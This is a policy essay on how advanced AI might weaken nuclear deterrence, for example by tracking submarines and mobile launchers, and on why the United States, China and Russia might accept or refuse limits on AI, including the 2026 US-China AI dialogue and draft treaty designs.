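Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the threat to nuclear forces in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article and explained their argument that November on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They see three ways an attacker could defeat retaliation: destroying all the weapons, disabling the network that commands them, or intercepting whatever is launched. They expect AI to help with each but doubt it will be enough.

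AI seems well suited to finding mobile missile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. It could train software on images of the launchers, some of which China has paraded through Beijing. By shrinking the area where a launcher might be, AI would reduce the number of warheads a nuclear attacker needs. It would help a conventional attacker less, unless it also gave the launcher's exact position.

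Even an exact position for a mobile launcher goes out of date while a weapon is in flight, and Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once. The defender could make tracking harder with simple methods, such as hanging nets over roads or driving the launchers at night and under cloud.

Decoys are especially useful against an attacker with a limited number of weapons. In the earlier example, an attacker that located 60 per cent of 50 launchers needed 60 shots, two for each, and left about 27 intact. Suppose the defender adds 150 convincing decoys. The attacker finds 120 objects, but its 60 shots cover only 30 of them, of which seven or eight are real launchers. About 44 launchers survive. If AI could tell launchers from decoys, the number would fall back to 27, so both sides would have reason to keep working on the problem.

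AI can also help a state hide its forces. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contrasts two views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the prospect of superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Edward Geist, of RAND, thinks AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". If Geist is right, a limit on AI could make the weaker state's missiles easier to find.

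### The search for submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar almost completely. Navies mostly have to listen for very quiet vessels against the noise of weather and shipping. AI could combine faint sounds with other clues, such as the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field or the small wake it leaves on the surface.

In the most thorough recent study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found real improvement only from applying AI to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. Even that improvement was gradual. Stefanick (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years and beyond, because the technologies used to hunt submarines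 can also protect them, and protection will probably improve faster.

Other forecasts are less reassuring. *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) describes an Australian study that forecast that missile submarines would lose their advantages within 30 years. The article from City St George's describes how ordinary internet cables on the seabed could act as giant microphones and detect a submarine crossing an ocean. That could show an attacker where a submarine had been, but the attacker would still have to follow it, and all the others at the same time, until ready to strike.

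Some countries' submarines are easier to track than others. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Chinese submarines also have to pass through known chokepoints to reach the open ocean. Sanchez's finding is about submarines that can hide today, so it is less reassuring for a navy whose submarines cannot. Russia and China can reduce the danger by keeping their submarines near home, where their own ships and sensors protect them.

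SIPRI expects large and diverse nuclear forces to remain fairly secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Pakistan would therefore gain more than Russia from limits on AI, even though both worry about stronger conventional opponents. China is somewhere in between, and SIPRI expects the American conventional weapons that worry China to become increasingly autonomous.

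A government may want protection long before the danger is real. A RAND report described by Government Executive (2018) warned that even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security". In 2026, Horowitz still found too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect the nuclear balance. A planner who has to guess may assume the worst, and would then value a limit on AI more than the technical studies justify.

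### Missile defence and command networks

AI might also help missile defences to tell warheads from decoys, which is one of their hardest tasks. But the software has to learn from examples, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals have strong reasons to hide their decoys or to feed it misleading data during missile tests. The interceptors would still take years to build, and other countries would notice them being built.

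A cyber attack on command networks is harder to assess. It might delay the order to retaliate and give the attacker time to destroy more weapons. But the attacker could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and would have to rely on a simulation built from incomplete knowledge of one of the best-protected systems in the world. Even an attack that cut off the leaders might not stop retaliation. British missile submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed.

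Analysts also disagree about how much it would help to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. Many academics think the few that got through would be so devastating that destroying the rest would hardly matter. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

This dispute is about the value of N in the model. Suppose AI reduces the number of American cities that would be hit from 20 to two. If the damage falls in proportion, N drops from 1,000 to 100, the expected damage falls to 5, and war is worth 60. If having two cities hit is nearly as unbearable as having 20 hit, N might still be 800, in which case the expected damage is 40 and war is worth only 25. The same technical advance therefore makes an attack attractive to one president and unthinkable to another, and Russian and Chinese planners cannot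 know which kind of president will be in office.

Weaker states can respond to the threat in ways that preserve deterrence but make accidents more likely. They might plan to launch on warning, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Suppose AI halves N to 500 and the weaker state responds by doubling q to 0.10. The expected damage is still 50, so the stronger state is no more tempted to attack, but any war between them is twice as likely to become nuclear. Both sides would benefit from a limit on AI that made such measures unnecessary.

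### How fast AI improves

Most of these doubts about AI depend on states having time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think what matters is whether AI improves faster than the threatened state adapts. If it does, the state may be vulnerable for a time.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes how the leading state might use AI-assisted research to develop systems that locate submarines and mobile launchers, guide missiles more precisely and intercept retaliatory strikes. Deep restraint on AI would slow this research. Studies of present-day sonar software cannot rule out the danger, because it comes from systems that AI would help develop.

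A paper hosted by OpenAI presents a thought experiment, not a forecast, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The next ten years would then bring as much progress as a century at the old rate, and navies would be operating submarines designed for a much less advanced opponent. The physical limits Sanchez describes would still apply, but his estimate of "decades" might no longer hold.

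Suppose a new tracking method takes 12 months to develop and the threatened state needs 36 months to counter it. If both start on the same day, the state is exposed for 24 months. A limit on AI that tripled the method's development time to 36 months would eliminate this period of exposure.

The limit helps much less if the threatened state does not notice the work. If that state learns about the method only when its rival starts to use it, the state is exposed for the full 36 months whether development took one year or three, and the limit has only postponed the danger. Winter-Levy thinks this could happen with software that makes better use of data a country already collects, because nothing visible changes. Fields of underwater sensors or new interceptors would be much easier to spot. A weaker state would therefore want inspections as well as a slower pace.

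Even a state with a sudden lead might hesitate to use it. Lalwani imagines officials telling an American president that an AI system has found every Chinese nuclear weapon, and doubts that the president would risk the country's survival on a system nobody could test in advance. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons in the 1940s. These are good reasons to think an attack unlikely, but the stronger state could still gain from its advantage without attacking, because a rival that believed an attack was possible might make concessions.

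### Coercion below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear weapons are much less useful for deterring small attacks than large ones. A government would not start a nuclear war because someone had shut down a port's computers, and potential attackers know this. India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 and Ukraine's attacks on Russian bomber bases show that having nuclear weapons does not prevent even some serious conventional attacks.

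An AI limit could expose a weaker state most in low-stakes disputes. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10, and each holds half. The stronger state can try to take the other half with a cyber campaign that costs it 1. The chance of a nuclear response is one in 10,000, which adds an expected loss of 0.1.

| | Attacker's chance of success | Attacker's payoff | Gain over its present share of 5 |
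|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker state has AI-assisted defences | 0.55 | 5.5 − 1 − 0.1 = 4.4 | None |
| A limit removes those defences | 0.80 | 8 − 1 − 0.1 = 6.9 | 1.9 |

One loss of 1.9 hardly matters to the weaker state, but ten would add up to 19, more than the 15 it would have to concede after abolition in the earlier example. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, uses the term "salami-slicing" for disempowering a rival in steps too small to provoke retaliation.

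But the weaker state can still set a limit. After the fourth or fifth slice, it might treat the next as a threat to its survival, and q would rise sharply. The attacker would not know where that limit was, so it would probably stop before taking all ten.

Past attempts to coerce nuclear-armed states have mostly gone badly. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, cyber attacks and information campaigns against them "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". By his figures, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but cannot make it do things it strongly opposes. This is good evidence about demands that threaten vital interests, such as North Korea's nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about smaller demands. Also, none of these attempts used AI much more capable than today's.

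AI may also help cyber attackers more than defenders, though Winter-Levy considers this an open question. If a limit took away the stronger state's best tools for breaking into networks, its cyber attacks might be less likely to succeed, and the weaker state would gain below the nuclear threshold as well as above it. A government that worries mainly about cyber attack therefore cannot tell from the military balance alone whether it should want a limit.

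### Where the competition would go instead

States tend to build what a treaty leaves out. Earlier treaties did not restrict some warships or, in the American interpretation, boost-glide weapons. A limit on the most capable AI systems would leave out far more, including drones, missiles, satellites and the chips and software inside them.

If a limit on AI shifted spending to other weapons, the richer state would have more to spend but might not gain more military strength. Suppose the United States and China each put 10 per cent of their 2025 military spending into advanced AI, and a limit frees all of it for warships. The United States then has $95 billion to spend and China about $34 billion. If $10 billion buys one unit of naval strength in the United States but three in China, where costs are generally lower, both countries gain about ten units. That would reduce the American lead in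 the Indian Ocean and could tip the balance around Taiwan towards China.

The real sums would be different because private companies pay for most of the advanced AI in the United States, and a limit would not transfer their money to the navy. It might free engineers and computers for narrower work, including software that tracks submarines. If so, the limit would slow the distant threat from AI-driven research but speed up the more ordinary threat from better sensors. Negotiators could try to limit military software too, but it would be as hard to inspect as the software in precision weapons.

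Limits on AI could either increase or reduce the pressure to expand nuclear arsenals. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) observes that a state can offset better tracking of its launchers by building more nuclear weapons. If a limit slowed the improvement in tracking, China would have less reason to add warheads. But if the limit also took away drones that China was counting on to defeat the US Navy, its leaders might rely more on nuclear threats. The model suggests they would not need to, since expected nuclear damage of 50 is already more than three times the level needed to deter an attack, but governments rarely feel that sure of their deterrent.

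Some of the competition that remained would do little harm. In the RAND study *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for advanced AI by becoming more resilient and learning to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They offer this as an alternative to restricting the pace of AI, but a country could do both. A country that used the time gained by a limit to build quieter submarines and better decoys would be safer if the limit later collapsed, and these would pose little threat to its rivals.

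## Whether the major powers would refuse AI limits for this reason

A government that wants AI to offset weak conventional forces would object to limits even if both sides' AI were equal. Another might care about the AI race itself. Equal AI would satisfy that government if it feared being stuck behind, but not if it wanted to keep a lead.

American and Chinese officials have talked almost entirely about the AI race. In their public remarks on AI in late 2026, neither Donald Trump, Xi Jinping nor the officials who run their talks cited weak conventional forces as a reason to refuse limits. This is only limited evidence of their motives, because neither government has proposed deep limits on AI to the other, and a government with a simpler reason to refuse need not mention its other reasons. Still, governments do sometimes make this kind of argument in public. Russia, for example, cites its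 rivals' conventional forces when it explains its nuclear weapons.

### American objections

Before Xi's state visit in September 2026, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he calls "super intelligence" or SI. But he told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful" with it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

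These objections are about the AI race. Trump did not say why he wants the lead, and military power could be part of the reason, but he did not present AI as a remedy for American weakness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, came closer to a security argument on 20 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But his argument was still about competition between American and Chinese AI.

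In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help the United States overcome China's biggest advantage, its mass, by which she meant more ships, missiles and people. She was not discussing a treaty, but an American negotiator could use the same argument against any agreement that covered military autonomy. It would be a poor argument against a limit on only the most capable AI systems.

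Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in early December 2026 that Washington still insists on "a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He was not discussing AI. But if the Pentagon came to believe that it needed advanced AI to keep this balance, it would have a reason to refuse AI limits.

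Some American politicians would go much further than Trump. Speaking only for herself, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### Chinese objections

In July 2025 Beijing published a global AI governance plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Xi promoted the organisation at that year's APEC summit as a way to make AI a "public good for the international community", while the United States rejected regulation by international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The plan mostly covers safety standards and spreading AI to poorer countries through shared infrastructure, training and open software. It does not propose a halt, so a Chinese official could support all of it and still reject deep limits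 on AI.

Beijing's main complaint is that Washington is holding it back. A Chinese initiative from October 2023 opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI. The argument became more pressing on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. According to HK01, a Hong Kong news site, data centres outside China now need an American licence before they can rent American chips to Chinese companies. Exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need special permission unless the buyer is American.

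China's commerce ministry said the new rules broke understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own curbs on exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Beijing's complaint was about fairness and trade, and did not depend on American conventional military strength.

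This complaint could easily lead to the claim that a freeze would lock in an American lead. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). This is an American's reading of Chinese motives. Chinese officials have not used the lock-in argument in their public accounts of the talks with Washington, which have not included a freeze.

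Some eminent Chinese scientists would accept a halt. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Yao and Zhang do not speak for the government, but they evidently did not think the American lead was a good enough reason to keep competing.

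In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked states, especially major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. This is the clearest link Beijing has drawn between AI and the military balance, and it supports limits. The position is consistent with a fear that AI would increase an opponent's existing advantages. In November 2026, China and the Netherlands jointly supported stronger international governance of military AI, with a role for the UN, according to 世界新聞網's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*.

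China's armed forces may see it differently. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than an opponent. A general counting on that speed to defeat a stronger navy would have the kind of objection Hicks's argument suggests, even if the foreign ministry never raised it.

### Russia's votes on autonomous weapons

Russia has opposed limits on military AI more openly than China has. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with Russia against, to adopt its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement. A year later Russia voted against a second resolution, joined only by Belarus and North Korea. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and the second set up informal consultations in New York, but neither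 restricted any weapon.

Russian diplomats say that AI limits should be discussed in an expert group under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and that the existing laws of war are enough. The group works by consensus, so Russia can block any proposal there. Russian diplomats have not based their argument on NATO's larger forces.

The votes are still consistent with the view that Russia wants autonomous weapons to offset those forces, but also with the simpler explanation that a country using such weapons in a war will resist restrictions regardless of the wider military balance. India also voted against the 2023 resolution, despite its conventional superiority over Pakistan.

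Russia's position on autonomous weapons is also weak evidence of how it would treat a limit on the most capable AI systems. Russia has much less compute than the United States or China and would remain far behind both in a freeze, but it might fall even further behind without one. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that nobody should have a monopoly. A leader who believed this and expected to lose the race would have some reason to want it stopped. After the Shenzhen summit, Ryabkov spoke about new military technologies but did not name AI in the remarks Kommersant reported.

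### What a freeze would lock in

The American lead is larger in compute than in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power sampled and China about 15 per cent. The sample is now old and probably covered no more than a fifth of the world's total. The study also counted machines by location, so China's share excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

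Rented chips matter a great deal. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that American chips would still supply about 65 per cent of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. The Straits Times gives the institute's forecasts for renting and smuggling, and the other shares can be calculated from them if the 65 per cent includes smuggled chips.

| Source of China's AI compute, end of 2027 | Share of the total |
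|---|---|
| Chinese chips | About 35% |
| American chips in rented foreign data centres | Nearly a third |
| Smuggled American chips | 7% |
| Other American chips | About 26% |

If the November rules stopped all the renting and smuggling, China would be left with about 61 per cent of its forecast compute. If the United States would otherwise have had five times as much compute as China, it would then have about eight times as much. Enforcement will not be perfect, and Chinese factories may make up some of the loss, though Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind. The wider gap would give Beijing good reason to demand an end to the chip rules before accepting a freeze on compute.

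The gap between models looks much smaller. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so people often treat the four months as the gap between the two countries.

The figure is only a rough guide to that gap. Chinese companies keep some models closed, and American companies release some open ones. Either country may have better models that it has not released. A developer can also improve its test scores by training on the answers of a rival's model, even if it could not build the next model alone. The figure does not show how many copies of a model each country could run, or whether its armed forces can use them.

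The design of a freeze would determine how much of the lead it preserved. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some test, the best Chinese model scores 92, and both countries gain two points a month. China is then four months behind.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Each country stops at its present level | The United States stays at 100 and China at 92 |
| Both may advance to a ceiling of 106 | The United States gets there in three months and China in seven, after which they are equal |
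| The same ceiling, with compute frozen at five to one | Equal models, but the United States can run five times as many copies |

A Chinese negotiator who feared being stuck behind would want the ceiling but not the freeze on compute. But this would let China catch up, which Trump wants to prevent. The two countries would still disagree about this if their conventional forces were equal.

### The dialogue and the Shenzhen documents

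The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. At the summit that followed, the two countries announced another exchange for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which are nearly the same except that the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI".

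The agenda was about managing risks while development continued, and neither side would have to give up any compute or capability. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) expected the two sides to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly. The consultant Paul Triolo said one incident they would likely report is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Bessent also wanted to compare methods of testing models before release.

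Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But he also thought Trump was freer to approve talks because he was confident in an American lead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If so, a Chinese advance could make talks harder while removing Beijing's fear of being stuck behind.

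After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. No written statement included this agreement. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Washington has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each attack. If both governments mean the same thing by the new understanding, it is broader than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

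The understanding does not test whether either country would accept a real military sacrifice. Both could keep their drones, targeting software and largest models, and Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with their competition.

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued that day does not mention AI, according to the full text from Interfax. The APEC summit's own document, also named after Shenzhen, commends the forum's efforts to advance discussion of AI, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). It also supports an APEC programme on AI for 2026 to 2030 and warns about data leaks and online fraud, the Russian magazine Profile reports. The leaders of APEC's 21 member economies did not agree to limit the development of AI.

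Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next exchange between Washington and Beijing was due on 27 November. A few days after that date, HK01 published a long review of US-Chinese relations that covered chips, tariffs and the coming G20 summit but did not mention any result from the exchange.

### How draft agreements treat the imbalance

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restricted research that would get around the limits. Members would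 move their AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

This ceiling is so low that a lead in compute would hardly matter for training. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, 1,000 of them need

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. China has far more chips than that. But the largest existing models took more than a hundred times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and a ban on new training would not erase them. Unless both countries also retired their best models, the United States would keep its present lead and China could not legally train its way past it. The draft would therefore need a rule about old models to answer the lock-in objection.

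The draft does not try to correct imbalances in other weapons. It limits the size of training runs for both civilian and military purposes, though a technical body could allow exceptions in fields it considered safe, such as self-driving cars. Existing targeting software and small AI models for drones would mostly still be allowed, which weakens the objection that a state needs AI to offset weak forces.

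Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) do not propose a treaty of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to use threats of sabotage to stop a rival from gaining dominance through AI, and they call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The sabotage would start with cyberattacks and, if necessary, extend to strikes on the rival's data centres. They also want the United States to deny advanced chips to hostile groups and strengthen its own production of chips and drones.

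Their approach would not change the conventional balance, but it depends on that balance more than a treaty would. A data centre is easier to attack than a missile silo because its location is known and it has no armour, so even a weaker state could threaten one. The weaker state would then have to deal with retaliation. If China bombed an American data centre, the United States could respond with conventional forces that can strike much farther from home than China's. China would have to rely on cyberattacks, or on the hope that its nuclear weapons would deter a large response.

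In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed international cooperation as the third step, after placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating within the industry. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. According to HK01, as Congress prepared to question Nvidia about its dealings with China in December, Amodei again asked it for tighter controls on chips for China and on the machines that make them, arguing that this would help with safety and the pace of development.

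Amodei's argument has some logic, because American companies can slow down more comfortably if they have a larger lead. To Beijing, though, it would look like an offer to slow the race after the United States had widened its lead. Tighter chip controls might therefore make Washington more willing to accept a limit and Beijing less willing.

Drafters could use several other devices, and each answers a different objection.

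| Device | Objection it could answer | Problem it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Limit only the most capable systems | AI is needed to offset weak forces | Ordinary military software keeps improving |
| Exempt military uses | The same | A state could train a banned model and call it military |
| Fix a ratio of compute | Fear of losing a lead, or of falling further behind | The weaker side must accept inferiority in writing |
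| Share the benefits of AI | Fear of being poorer for stopping | Useful models and knowledge may also help the other side's forces |
| Link AI to missile defence or conventional forces | AI limits would expose another weakness | More issues on which the talks can fail |

Governments already exempt military uses from AI rules. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. These exemptions do little harm in laws that mainly protect citizens from unfair or unsafe products. They would be more harmful in an agreement meant to stop superintelligence, because a military laboratory would be one of the most likely places for someone to build it.

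### Linking AI limits to other weapons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how linkage can make an agreement possible. The United States and Britain wanted Japan to accept three tons of battleships for every five that each of them had. Japan wanted a better ratio but accepted this one after they promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. With weaker American and British bases nearby, a smaller Japanese fleet was enough. The ratio still caused resentment, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

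A similar bargain on AI might let China accept a smaller share of compute if the United States limited its missile interceptors. Having less compute would then be less dangerous for China, because AI could do less to help American defences stop a Chinese retaliatory strike. But at Reykjavik in 1986, linking nuclear cuts to missile defence helped prevent an agreement that the two sides were otherwise close to reaching.

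Linkage can raise or lower the chance of an agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose negotiators have a 70 per cent chance of settling the terms of an AI limit, and the weaker state would then have a 40 per cent chance of signing if nobody dealt with its other weaknesses. The chance of success is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 per cent. Now suppose that a limit on missile defence would remove the weaker state's doubts, and that negotiators have a 60 per cent chance of agreeing on that limit.

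| Issues in the agreement | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| AI and missile defence | 0.7 × 0.6 | 42% |
| AI, missile defence and conventional forces | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Adding missile defence raises the chance of success by half, but adding conventional forces as well makes success less likely than in talks on AI alone. The calculation assumes that the issues are independent, which is too pessimistic if concessions on one can be traded for concessions on another. But in this example, linking missile defence helps only if the chance of agreeing on it is above 40 per cent. Given Washington's record on missile defence, the real chance is probably lower.

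The US-Chinese dialogue on AI is already linked to trade, because it began inside the trade consultations. This gives Beijing an obvious place to raise chip controls, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt talks about AI agents hacking hospitals.

The two governments have kept military matters more separate from the AI talks. They announced the AI incident channel alongside faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but neither depends on the other. In November their officers met in Washington to discuss crises and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it, but the AI talks have not had to wait for it.

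Separate talks on AI limits and American missile defence make sense as long as neither Beijing nor Moscow has named missile defence as its reason for refusing AI limits. If one of them did, Washington would have to decide whether the limits were worth a concession. Until then, an American negotiator who brought missile defence into the AI talks would be adding a dispute that nobody has managed to settle in more than twenty years of trying.
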